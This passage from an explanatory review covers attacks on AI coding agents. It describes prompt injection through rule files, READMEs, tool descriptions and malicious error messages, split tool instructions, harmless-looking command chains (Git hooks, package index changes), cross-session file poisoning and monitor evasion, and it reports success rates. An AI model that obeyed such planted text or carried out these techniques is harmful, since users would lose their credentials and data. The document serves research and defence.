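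Kumar and Maple also suggest that pressure to improve a metric contributes. They compare the agent's behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model raises a score in a way its developers or users did not intend, and they cite a study of real incidents in which coding agents optimised the wrong metric. However, every full session in their experiment included the complaint about a low score, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of the complaint's effect.

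A third explanation is that when a harmful answer appears as a string in a program, the model treats it as data rather than as something it is telling the user. The data-file and code-fix conditions are direct evidence that neither framing is enough by itself, but the framing could still matter once a session is under way. Kumar and Maple cite RedCode, an earlier benchmark in which agents accepted unsafe operations more readily in code than in ordinary language.

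The effect of context built up over several turns has the most direct support, because the full session succeeded where a similar one-step request failed. MT-AgentRisk adds some evidence from another setting, where inserting simple, unrelated tasks between turns made attacks on Claude more successful. But built-up context has several components, and the Copilot study didn't test them separately.

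The harmful answers that the agent has already written may help explain why no backend stopped partway through, since earlier attacks have used harmful examples to weaken refusals. They can't explain why the agent wrote the first harmful batch.

### Removing one stage at a time

Researchers could test these explanations separately by removing or changing one part of the Copilot session at a time. They could replace any removed part with a neutral exchange to keep the number of turns constant, except when testing the effect of the number of turns.

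| Change to the session | What it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all remarks about the score | pressure to improve a metric | the agent refuses more often |
| Ask for the harmful answers in a chat reply instead of in the code | harmful text treated as data | the agent refuses more often |
| Replace the pipeline work and harmless examples with unrelated programming | context related to the harmful request, as opposed to session length alone | the agent refuses more often |
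| Give an ordinary business reason for the job | the safety-research story | the agent refuses more often |
| Put the content of the whole session into one message | the effect of separate turns | the agent refuses more often |

The last change would show whether spreading the content over turns matters, but not whether training caused the weakness. To test the training explanation, researchers could train two copies of an open model, one on refusals of single requests and the other on the same number of refusals partway through long jobs. If only the second copy refused reliably in the full workflow, that would directly support the explanation.

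Removing stages could also give a misleading result, because the full workflow succeeded every time. If the score remarks and the safety-research story were each enough to make the agent comply, removing either one would change nothing, and both would look irrelevant. So the researchers should also start from the single code fix, which almost always failed, and add the stages one at a time and in pairs.

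Each trial should use a new session and count only the first harmful batch. If removing a stage lowered compliance from 100% to 90%, 29 independent sessions would give a 95% chance of at least one refusal, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$. At 29 sessions each, running the original session and the five altered versions on four backends would take about 700 sessions, and the pairs would require more.

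## How can an outsider steer the agent's workflow?

In the Copilot study, the attacker was the operator and could type every request. An outsider has to put text or code where the agent will come across it during someone else's work, and the choice of place matters a great deal. In one experiment, the same malicious text succeeded in 9% of trials when it was in a document and in 93% when the agent received it as an error message.

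### Where outside material enters a session

Some outside material reaches the model before the agent takes its first step. The agent framework loads tool descriptions and project rule files, which contain standing instructions for work on a project. Many tools come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Whoever runs a server also writes its tool descriptions.

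Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a hostile tool description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. In the company's demonstration, a description led Claude Desktop to add a command whenever it ran something through a different tool. The added command opened the user's home folder to everyone on the machine.

Other material arrives as the agent works:

| Material | When it reaches the agent | Who may have written it |
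|---|---|---|
| Project rule files | at the start of the session | whoever published the rules or the repository |
| Tool descriptions | when the framework connects to the server | whoever runs the server |
| Documentation, source code and tests | when the agent opens or runs them | anyone who contributed to the repository |
| Tool results and logs | when the agent calls the tool or opens the log | whoever controls the tool or the data behind it |
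| Error messages | when the agent's own action fails | whoever controls the component that failed |

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, use a simple formula that helps to compare these routes:

$$\text{attack success rate} = R \times C.$$

Here $R$ is the share of sessions in which the agent reads the planted text, and $C$ is the share of those sessions in which it follows the text's instructions. For a rule file that the framework loads automatically, $R = 1$. For a comment deep in the source code, $R$ may be low, so the attack fails in many sessions however persuasive the text is.

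### Planted rule files

Rule files are a good place to hide malicious instructions because developers often copy these files from the internet. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an early test of this attack, which they ran in 2025 using a system called AIShellJack. The system contains 314 malicious instructions that cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

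In each test, AIShellJack loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the assistant a normal programming task in one of five codebases, and recorded the commands the assistant ran. The assistants were 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using models that included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. They were similar across codebases, so the range probably reflects differences between the assistants, the models or the kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is how all these assistants process outside text, rather than a bug in one product. The attacks worked on both products, but the success rate could double from one set-up to another, which suggests that the product and model matter too.

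The planted instructions didn't have to spell out every step. When one instruction was to find cloud credentials, the agent began by searching the whole disk, identified this as inefficient, and narrowed the search to the user's home folder. Leaving such details to the agent helps an outsider who has never seen the victim's machine. The victim's own agent did the planning, whereas in DecompBench GPT-4o had to split each harmful task into workable steps.

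### What the user asks for

An outsider can also plant malicious code instead of instructions. The attack then works if the agent simply runs the code. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the user's request affects this risk. Its benchmark, CIPR, uses 20 real repositories in which the researchers hid code that sends a secret to an outside server. They put the code either in a file that the task involves or in a script that this file calls.

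The experiment combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request and three sets of rules for the agent. Each of the 48 combinations ran on 20 repositories, once with each of the two hiding places, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful only if a mock server received the secret.

| Task | Attack succeeds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
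| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the gap between tasks as up to 4.5-fold, although 45.5% is 5.3 times 8.6%.

The malicious code was in the project's build configuration for the installation task and in a test file for the other three tasks. The large gap between running the tests and fixing a bug therefore comes from the user's request, not from where the attacker put the code. An agent that runs all the tests also runs the poisoned one, while an agent fixing a bug is more selective about what it opens and runs. The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing the project. A check on the agent's commands would have little reason to flag the test run, since the user asked for it.

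The wording of the request mattered less. Zhu and colleagues collected 635 usable prompts from social media, sorted them into 15 styles and compared three of these with a neutral wording. Very short, indirect requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 49%. A cut of that size would lower a 23% success rate, the average over all runs, to about 18%. Typing errors and vague language made no clear difference.

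Even the effect of short requests is uncertain. The researchers chose the three styles that had differed most from the neutral wording in a pilot on part of the same benchmark, and selecting them this way tends to exaggerate differences. The overall effect of wording was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$).

The paper also gives two conflicting explanations for the effect. One is that the agent stops sooner and runs less of the project. The other is that it explores more thoroughly and finds the malicious code. Counting the files opened and commands run in each session would show which is right.

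Rules that told the agent to be careful about security made it warn the user more often, but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the code had run.

Smaller experiments with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code gave different overall success rates. Running tests was still the most dangerous task in every set-up, and drew the fewest warnings.

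### Where the text sits in the repository

Day and colleagues kept the request the same and varied the repository. They planted an instruction to run a harmless script, then asked an agent to explain what the codebase does. If the script ran, it printed two markers that proved the attack had worked.

The largest test covered 100 open-source repositories. A coding agent had scored each one for modularity, meaning how cleanly its code is divided into separate parts. The instruction was at the start of the README, the introductory document that an agent usually reads first.

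| Modularity score | Agent reads the instruction ($R$) | Agent complies after reading it ($C$) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent nearly always read the README, so most of the difference comes from $C$. The reason is unclear because the researchers compared existing repositories instead of reorganising the same ones. Modular repositories may differ in other ways that affect compliance, such as programming language, since success varied 2.3-fold between languages. Comparing more and less modular versions of the same few repositories would be a better test.

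File depth affected $R$ more. When the instruction was in source code, attacks succeeded 38% of the time two folder levels down, where much of the main code is, and 8.5% four levels down, because the agent opened fewer of the deeper files. Four levels down, it also complied less often with the instructions it did read.

Compliance also depended on where the instruction appeared in the README. It fell from 8% when a plain instruction was at the start to 2% when it was at the end. But when the researchers surrounded the instruction with imitations of the markers that separate messages in the model's input, compliance rose from 6% at the start to 20% at the end. The model's reasoning referred to the text as system instructions.

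These figures are much lower than the 31–48% compliance in the modularity test. The position test used only ten repositories and may have worded the instruction differently, so only the comparisons within each test are reliable.

Rule files can also help the defender. A file that prohibited running scripts found in the repository cut the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. Adding a warning about prompt injection to the main folder's name made no clear difference. In the few sessions where the model's reasoning mentioned the name, the model treated prompt injection as the project's topic.

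All of these results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b, in one framework, OpenCode, with one user request. The CIPR results show that a different request could change the success rate severalfold. The layout study is therefore better evidence that layout can matter than of how much it matters for agents in general.

### The same text as a document, a log and an error

In the layout study, some instructions failed because the agent never opened the file. *CARI* removes that explanation. The researchers wrote one malicious text for each of three actions: collecting local account details, sending an API key (a password for a service) to an outside address, and loosening a file's permissions. They then delivered exactly the same text in three ways:

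- **Document.** The text is in a guide to debugging the project.
- **Log.** The text is in a record connected with the current failure, but the agent's latest action did not produce it.
- **Error.** A service returns the text when the agent's own request to it fails.

The user's request directed the agent to the material in every case, so $R$ was 1 throughout. Each figure below covers 45 trials.

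| Where the text appears | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 8.9% (4) | 2.2% (1) |
| Log | 35.6% (16) | 57.8% (26) |
| Error | 93.3% (42) | 97.8% (44) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the order is the same for both models. For the API key, the error worked 93.3% of the time on both models, and the document never worked.

However, the text may suit an error message better than a document. The *CARI* attacks present each malicious action as a way to recover from a failure, which makes more sense just after a failure. An attacker who planned to use a document would word the text differently. AIShellJack's instructions, written for rule files, succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. The experiment shows that placement can determine whether a given text works, but not that planted files are safe. A fairer comparison would use the most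 effective text for each route.

### Why an agent cannot ignore error messages

A coding agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so it relies on error messages to know what to repair. A genuine message may report that a package is missing and give the command that installs it, and a good agent runs that command. A malicious message can take the same form, describing a plausible fault and then a harmful remedy. *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla in which a package is designed to fail so that the agent follows its recovery instructions. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a related attack through the records of an error-tracking service.

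*CARI* frames the problem as one of authority. Suppose one team runs a backend service and another team's agent tests against it. The service has the authority to report its own faults, but it has no authority over the other team's files, passwords or command line. The attack works because the agent responds to a report about the service by acting on its own team's systems.

An agent that believed the diagnosis but ignored the advice would miss some real fixes, because legitimate advice often requires a local change too. If the service rejects a request because a setting is missing, the right response may be to edit a local configuration file. The agent would have to work out whether the proposed remedy follows from the fault, which is difficult when the attacker controls the service and can invent the fault as well.

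### What the malicious errors achieved

The main *CARI* experiment used four versions of a small to-do-list application, written in Python, Go, Java and Rust. The agent had to find out why the application was failing and repair it, while the attacker controlled the backend's replies. The ten attacks included copying an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines), installing a package of the attacker's choice and deleting the agent's own history. All the secrets were fake, and every destination was a local server.

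Five models each faced every attack in every language 15 times. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, at 86.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest, at 99.0%. The programming language made almost no difference.

Some of the ten attacks are mild. An agent debugging a connection might reasonably print an IP address, so that attack's 100% success rate is not very alarming. But the serious attacks also succeeded often. The agents sent the fake SSH key to the attacker's server in 98% of trials and the fake API key in 94%. The least successful attack, which added a key that would let the attacker log in later, worked in 80% of trials.

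These trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple framework for research. The researchers also ran the Python attacks in two commercial frameworks, with 15 trials per attack. The table includes seven of the ten attacks and the average of all ten:

| Attack | GPT-5.4-mini, research framework | GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.5, research framework | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
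| Delete the agent's history | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Install a chosen package | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Send out an SSH key | 93.3% | 93.3% | 100% | 60.0% |
| Send out an API key | 93.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Collect account details | 86.7% | 13.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Loosen file permissions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a login key | 40.0% | 0% | 93.3% | 0% |
| **Average of all ten** | **84.7%** | **61.3%** | **98.0%** | **58.7%** |

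Three attacks account for most of the increase in success rates against Codex and Claude Code. Their original messages openly named sensitive commands or files, so the researchers reworded them in vaguer, diagnostic language with the same goal. The success rate for collecting account details rose to 73.3% in Codex and 40.0% in Claude Code. The other two attacks had never worked in either product, but their new versions succeeded 33.3% to 46.7% of the time.

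Replacing the originals with the rewritten versions raises the average across the ten attacks to about 75% in Codex and 71% in Claude Code. Part of the apparent resistance was therefore a response to suspicious wording, which an attacker can change.

Both products ran with default settings that let the agent run commands and reach the local servers without approval. The success rates might be lower where a person approves each command, and might differ in a larger project. The researchers expect the attack to work beyond their to-do list, but do not claim the percentages will stay the same.

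### A source that stays active

A service the attacker controls can respond to what the agent does, unlike a planted file. In another *CARI* test, the service first told the agent to collect local network details. After receiving evidence that the agent had done so, it requested a map of other machines, and then credentials. Three models each completed all three stages in all 15 of their trials. The attacker had fixed the sequence in advance, so the service only had to check which stage the agent had reached.

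This resembles the staged sessions in which an operator leads an agent towards a harmful goal, except that the user is innocent and asks only for a repair. The later requests come from the service.

One of the ten attacks comes closer to the strict definition of a workflow-level attack. The service returns instructions to rebuild a cache, run the validation again, and expect failures until attempt 100. Rebuilding and rerunning are ordinary steps, and the harm comes from repeating them. In successful attacks, the agents used an average of 12 million tokens (the word fragments that models process and customers pay for), compared with about 6,000 for the same task without the attack.

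Codestral used 45 million tokens, which raises that average considerably. For the other four models, the attack multiplied token use by 491 to 1,340.

Doubling the number of attempts more than doubled the cost, and the agent loop suggests why. The framework sends the conversation back to the model at every step, and each attempt makes it longer. If each attempt adds $t$ tokens and the framework resends everything once per attempt, $N$ attempts use

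$$t + 2t + \dots + Nt = \frac{tN(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Doubling a large $N$ would then roughly quadruple the total. In the experiment, going from 50 to 100 attempts multiplied token use by between 2.2 and 3.4, depending on the model. The research framework had no limit on the number of steps, and such a limit would cap the cost.

A malicious service can also attack every agent that uses it. When ten agents shared a malicious backend, it compromised an average of 8.5 with GPT-5.4-mini and 9.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates match the single-agent averages in the table above, so sharing the backend did not make individual agents more vulnerable.

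The researchers also got agents to copy the malicious text into new files, which spread it to later agents. In a small test of safeguards, general warnings did little. Strict rules stopped most attacks but also blocked much legitimate work.

### One instruction split across several channels

In the *CARI* attacks, each error message contains a complete malicious request. An outsider who controls a tool server can also split the request between the server's tool descriptions and tool results, much as an operator can split a harmful task between messages. The ASSET Research Group calls this technique GhostSplice. The details below come from an August report in The Hacker News (2026).

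In ASSET's example, the server offers a tool described as a project integrity check. The description lists four blandly named fields and mentions no sensitive files. Later, a project scan returns instructions for which files to put in which fields, supposedly for verification. The files include a private key and customer records. When the agent fills in the fields and calls the tool, it sends the files' contents to the attacker.

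Splitting the request in two raised average compliance across 11 models from 42% to 82%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each went from 0% to 100%. If all three are among the 11, as seems likely, they account for about 27 of the 40 percentage points, and the other eight models rose by an average of 17.5 points. Those eight would also have complied with the undivided request about 58% of the time on average, so most of them resisted it less to begin with.

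Splitting may not account for all of the increase. The Hacker News describes the undivided request as blunt, while the divided one looks like a routine form. ASSET found that a plain form worked better than an elaborate story about compliance rules, because the story contained claims the model could flag as doubtful. A cleaner test would put the same description and file list together in one tool result. If compliance stayed near 82%, the harmless wording would be responsible for the increase, whereas a fall towards 42% would mean that splitting was responsible.

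Whether GhostSplice meets the strict definition of a workflow-level attack depends on what the check inspects. Neither fragment contains all the instructions for the theft, but the second names sensitive files. A filter that searched tool results for references to private keys could flag that fragment, and a check that read the final tool call's contents could find the key itself.

The framework again made a large difference. GPT-5.4 complied 90% of the time in Cursor, 100% in Codex and 0% in Claude Code. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied in ASSET's direct testing, but it always complied in a Cursor test that split the request into three pieces. A score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% throughout, but in one test it removed the obvious secrets and still sent source code containing a working key.

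GhostSplice also requires more access than a poisoned README does. The developer must already have connected the attacker's server, and the agent must be able to read the files. ASSET ran its tests in isolated projects with fake credentials and did not report a real theft.

Some separate evidence suggests that splitting helps an attacker who controls a tool server. In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang and Zhao (2026) studied 114 malicious MCP servers and found that success depended on which part of the server held the malicious logic, and that spreading the logic over several parts often worked better than keeping it in one.

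## Can ordinary commands and saved files combine into an attack?

Both halves of a GhostSplice instruction reach the agent's conversation, where a monitor could in principle put them together. In other attacks, one step leaves a setting or file on the computer that makes a later step harmful. Five coding agents triggered the harmful effect in 96.6% of 2,525 trials of such attacks, published in July 2026, while doing an ordinary task for the user. Saved files can also carry an attack into a new session that starts without the old conversation.

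### Two harmless commands with a harmful effect

Programs constantly read what other programs have written. Git, the version-control program that most developers use, can run scripts called hooks whenever a developer records a change, and a setting specifies which folder holds them. Suppose an outsider publishes a project with a malicious hook in one of its folders. The setup instructions include pointing Git to that folder, as some legitimate projects' instructions do, and the agent follows them. Changing the setting runs no code, but when the agent records its first change, normally a harmless step, Git runs the outsider's script.

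The July experiments used MOSAIC, a system that generates attacks of this kind. It describes each command $c$ by the state it can write, $P_c$, and the state it can read, $Q_c$. Command $a$ can feed command $b$ when

$$P_a \cap Q_b \neq \varnothing.$$

In the Git example, the location of the hooks folder is in both sets. MOSAIC links two to four commands so that each one feeds the next.

To find links that work in practice, its developers collected 30,180 public records of security flaws and exploits. They kept 454 that demonstrate a usable command-line mechanism, and dropped any whose mechanism a software fix had since removed. They then sorted these into 13 families according to how the state passes between commands. The left-hand column below is only for orientation and isn't part of MOSAIC:

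| What the later command relies on | MOSAIC's families |
|---|---|
| Settings it picks up automatically | environment variables; repository metadata; Git submodules and hooks |
| How it reads its own command line | file names mistaken for options; scripts that wrap other commands; splitting of text into words |
| Where files really are | paths and symbolic links; folders that confine a program; the boundary between a container and its host |
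| Programs that run later or with more rights | package installation scripts; scheduled jobs and services; privileged helpers |
| What the terminal displays | hidden control codes in text |

This attack only needs the agent to run normal commands, because the harm happens inside the programs it runs. An attack that uses an injected error message also has to get the agent to accept a suspicious remedy.

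### A marker that only a real attack can produce

MOSAIC turned 101 chains into test cases. Each case had a harmless user request, files that an outsider could have planted, and the expected commands and side effect. The agent received only the request and the files.

An attack counted as successful only if the command record showed one command setting up the state and a later one using it. The attack also had to leave a marker that only a working attack could produce, such as a file on the host computer when the attack was meant to escape from a container. Requiring the marker excludes sessions in which the agent ran the expected commands but they had no harmful effect.

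Each case ran once with every combination of five agents and five models:

| Agent | All chains | Two commands | Three commands | Four commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 97.4% | 100% | 97.7% | 96.0% |
| Trae Agent | 96.8% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Claude Code | 96.6% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 96.2% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| Codex | 95.8% | 98.1% | 96.0% | 94.7% |

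The model mattered just as little, with attack success rates ranging from 95.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 97.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most failures occurred because the agent found another way to finish the user's task, which was more likely with a longer chain. When the researchers forced agents onto the intended route, the attacks worked, so the earlier failures didn't show that the agents were being cautious.

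The researchers also planted explicit malicious instructions with the same goals. Claude Code carried out 2.2% of those written in the AIShellJack style and 0.8% of those in other common styles, compared with 96.6% for the command chains. AIShellJack had a much higher success rate in its own tests, but those used different products, models and goals, so the drop doesn't measure how much agents have improved.

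The 96.6% figure applies when a task leads the agent directly to a working attack. MOSAIC wrote each user request to fit the planted files, but a real outsider can't choose what the user asks for, and the CIPR experiments showed that the request can matter a lot. All 101 chains had also already worked when the researchers ran the commands without an agent. Planting the same files in projects and giving agents requests written by other people would give a fairer estimate of the everyday risk.

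### Harmless tools that combine in the same way

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports similar behaviour when agents combine tools. In its main example, one tool checks configuration files, which contain passwords, and writes a report to a temporary file. Another tool posts a report to a team's web address. The first tool has no network access and the second has no permission to read password files, but an agent that runs the first and then the second can send the passwords out.

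Three Gemini Flash models completed between 72.9% and 84.5% of attacks that combined ordinary commands and saved files. Five scanners that inspect each tool before installation flagged none of the tools. This result was arguably correct, because no single tool contained malicious code.

Some of the attacks began with a routine work order that asked the agent to run the check and post the result. In those cases the agent followed the order, and its mistake was not noticing what the report contained. The three models also come from one developer, so the range is weak evidence about other model families.

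### A file without its history

MOSAIC's attacks can finish within one task, but saved files also let an attack span several sessions. Suppose the employee who wants the customer list spreads the work over a week. On Monday, the employee asks the agent to query the customer table and save the rows to a shared folder, supposedly for an internal sales report. On Thursday, the employee starts a new session and asks the agent to compress the folder and send it to an outside contractor. The agent can see the file's name, date and rows, but its prompt doesn't include Monday's request or the condition that the rows were for internal use.

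The file has lost its provenance, the record of who created it, from what, and why. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the provenance gap and calls the Thursday agent an "innocent executor". The person who types Thursday's request may also be innocent, for example a colleague who sends that folder every week.

A workflow-level attack gets past a check on single steps. Here, even a check that reads a whole session can fail. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the two sessions, and let $C(\tau) = 1$ when such a check passes session $\tau$. The attack then satisfies

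$$C(\tau_1) = C(\tau_2) = 1, \quad \text{and yet} \quad V(\tau_1, \tau_2) = 1,$$

where $V = 1$ again means that the sessions together break the policy.

A check that opened the file on Thursday would probably detect a customer list, but the contents don't always show whether sending it is allowed. A file with the same columns might list only customers who had agreed to share their details with the contractor. The check needs information about where the rows came from to tell the two files apart.

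### Testing attacks across separate sessions

Lin and colleagues automated this kind of attack, which they call context-fractured decomposition. A small Llama model without safety restrictions splits a forbidden goal into requests that read or write files. If a simulated check rejects a request, the model splits it again, up to four levels deep. The target agent performs the early requests in separate sessions that share files but not conversation history. A final request in a fresh session combines the files.

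The target was a team of agents that plan, write and run Python code to analyse data, not a commercial coding product. The system prompt prohibited the agents from outputting exact values from their input files, and an attack succeeded if it obtained those values without any refusal. Many of the 53 tasks are ordinary questions, such as which hotel in Paris has the highest rating. The test therefore measures whether splitting a task gets around this rule, which stands in for a ban on data theft.

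| Model | Split across sessions | Best of five other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 56.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 37.1% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20.1% | 7.6% |

The split attack did best on five of the six models, by 1 to 18 percentage points. The paper claims an improvement of up to 28.14 points, which matches the split attack's lead over Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another method, Tree of Attacks, did better than Crescendo on that model, so the lead over the best alternative was 17.9 points.

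These figures don't show how much the separate sessions contributed. Lin and colleagues didn't report a run with the same split requests in one continuous conversation, so the gain could come mostly from the splitting. The models are also fairly old.

A defender could try to restore the missing history by collecting the requests from every session. The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the monitor. It flagged 60% of Crescendo conversations. It flagged 47% of the split attacks when given only their smallest requests, and 26% when given the full series mixed with unrelated harmless requests. The 60% and the 26% aren't directly comparable because the Crescendo conversations had no harmless requests mixed in. But the fall from 47% to 26% suggests that collecting everything helps less when the attacker's requests are scattered among ordinary ones, as they would be in a company's logs.

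### Skills that meet through a saved file

In the tests so far, the attacker either wrote the requests or planted files for a single task. An attacker can also publish skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, code and other files that an agent uses for a particular job. Developers often install skills published by strangers. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls two skills that the victim uses in different sessions.

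In the main example, the user asks for a summary of customer support records. One malicious skill has the agent add a note to the summary file that a copy must also go to a second address for record-keeping. In a new session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary to the company's support portal. A second malicious skill has the agent carry out any pending actions in the file, so it submits the summary and also sends a copy to the attacker's address.

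The researchers' benchmark, SkillRelayBench, has 30 pairs of tasks from ten areas of business. It tests three kinds of contamination, and the malicious part of the first skill can be in its instructions, code or other files. This gives $30 \times 3 \times 3 = 270$ cases. Seven model configurations in three frameworks each ran every case once, for 1,890 runs. The second session started with an empty conversation but the same workspace.

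| Model and framework | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds through the saved file | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 77.4% | 61.1% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini CLI | 75.9% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 70.4% | 56.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex | 68.1% | 41.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 59.3% | 53.3% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 55.2% | 42.6% | 77.4% |
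| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 46.7% | 35.6% | 57.4% |
| **All runs** | **64.7%** | **50.2%** | **76.3%** |

In 53.0% of runs, the agent completed the user's task and also did what the attacker wanted. A user who checked only that the summary had reached the portal would notice nothing wrong.

Attacks succeeded more often when the agent completed both tasks (69% of runs) than when it did not (50%). Limited capability may partly explain this, since Claude Haiku 4.5 has both the lowest attack success rate and the lowest completion rate.

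The success rate through the saved file is the better measure of danger across sessions. The overall rate also includes runs where the harm came about in another way, for example during the first session. The three kinds of contamination differed on this measure:

- **False information (61.0%).** The file contains a wrong fact, such as a software fault marked as resolved when only a workaround exists.
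- **Planted instructions (49.5%).** The file contains an extra request, as in the support example.
- **Misplaced data (40.0%).** The file contains private records that the later task has no permission to use.

False information worked best, even though the file need not contain any instruction. A filter that searches files for hidden commands would miss a false status report, and the agent has no obvious reason to doubt a result from earlier work.

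However, the attacker has a large advantage in this benchmark because both skills are malicious, and the second tells the agent to use the contaminated content. The results don't show how often an agent would use that content with a harmless second skill, the more likely situation if an attacker gets only one skill installed. Researchers could measure this by pairing each malicious first skill with the harmless version of the second, which already exists for every scenario.

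GPT-5.4 judged both the attacks and the completed tasks, and it was also one of the models tested. Most of the tasks involve business documents. Only nine of the 270 cases involve attempts to damage software. Those attempts succeeded through the saved file 79.4% of the time, but nine cases are too few to generalise from.

### A poisoned example that changes later installations

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) needed only one malicious skill for their attack. They hid harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of the skill's documentation. Agents tend to copy these examples and templates when they do a related task. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand 81 handwritten samples into 1,070.

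Across eight combinations of model and framework, agents ran the harmful code in 2.3% to 27.1% of trials. The paper also reports higher rates, 11.6% to 33.5%, which include trials where the agent wrote the code but didn't run it. Technical errors ended more than 60% of trials in two combinations, which lowered their rates. For MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, agents ran the code in 25.5% of all trials but in 72% of those without an error.

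A nine-line script was the only sample that all three models tested in Claude Code ran. It added the attacker's server to the places where Python's package installer looks for software. The change looks like routine setup and does no damage at first. But the settings file remains after the session ends, so the installer may fetch the attacker's software days later, even if a developer installs a package by hand without an agent.

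### What clearing the conversation removes

Starting a new conversation helps against attacks that depend on the old one. The Crescendo attack succeeded 44% of the time when Lin and colleagues deleted the first turn of the conversation, and 29% of the time when they deleted the first three. The Copilot attack might weaken in the same way.

For attacks that pass through the computer, the conversation matters much less:

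| Attack | What persists | Who or what acts later | Does clearing the conversation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC's command chains | settings, links and scripts on the computer | an ordinary program that the agent runs | no, because the program never reads the conversation |
| Context-fractured decomposition | harmless-looking files | a new agent session with a routine request | no, and it hides the purpose of the earlier requests |
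| SkillRelayBench | files or database records with planted content | a new agent session with the second malicious skill | not enough, as half of all runs still completed the attack through the file |
| Poisoned skills | changed configuration files | a package installer, started by an agent or a person | no, because the file remains |

Like DecompBench, SkillRelayBench always cleared the conversation, so it can't show whether keeping it would have made the agents more or less careful.

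Clearing the conversation helps even less when the harmful text is in a file that the framework loads into every new conversation. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes attacks that add a section to an agent's memory file. After a restart, the agent reads that section as its own writing. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) uses a similar design in 486 test cases, where the attack has to persist after the conversation is lost and then affect a harmless request.

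Getting text into such a file may be the hard part. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex rarely overwrote their own memory files in response to outside content, but that malicious text already in the files could affect both the current session and later ones. The paper compares this to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which a site saves malicious code and delivers it to later visitors. An attacker may not need the agent to add the text, since developers copy these files from strangers, as they do other rule files.

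Deleting the files along with the conversation would stop an attack that needs more than one session, but it would also block the user's work. In all 30 SkillRelayBench scenarios, the second task needs the file from the first. Deletion would also come too late for a MOSAIC chain that had already finished within a single task.

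## What has been shown on real products and seen in real attacks?

Attackers already use saved settings files in this way. In May and June 2026, malicious packages and a worm planted commands that Claude Code and similar tools run automatically when a session starts. In the main known attack by an operator, Anthropic says, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful of them. Researchers have since demonstrated other attacks on current products, in tests that harmed nobody.

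### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign whose targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. After detecting the activity, Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

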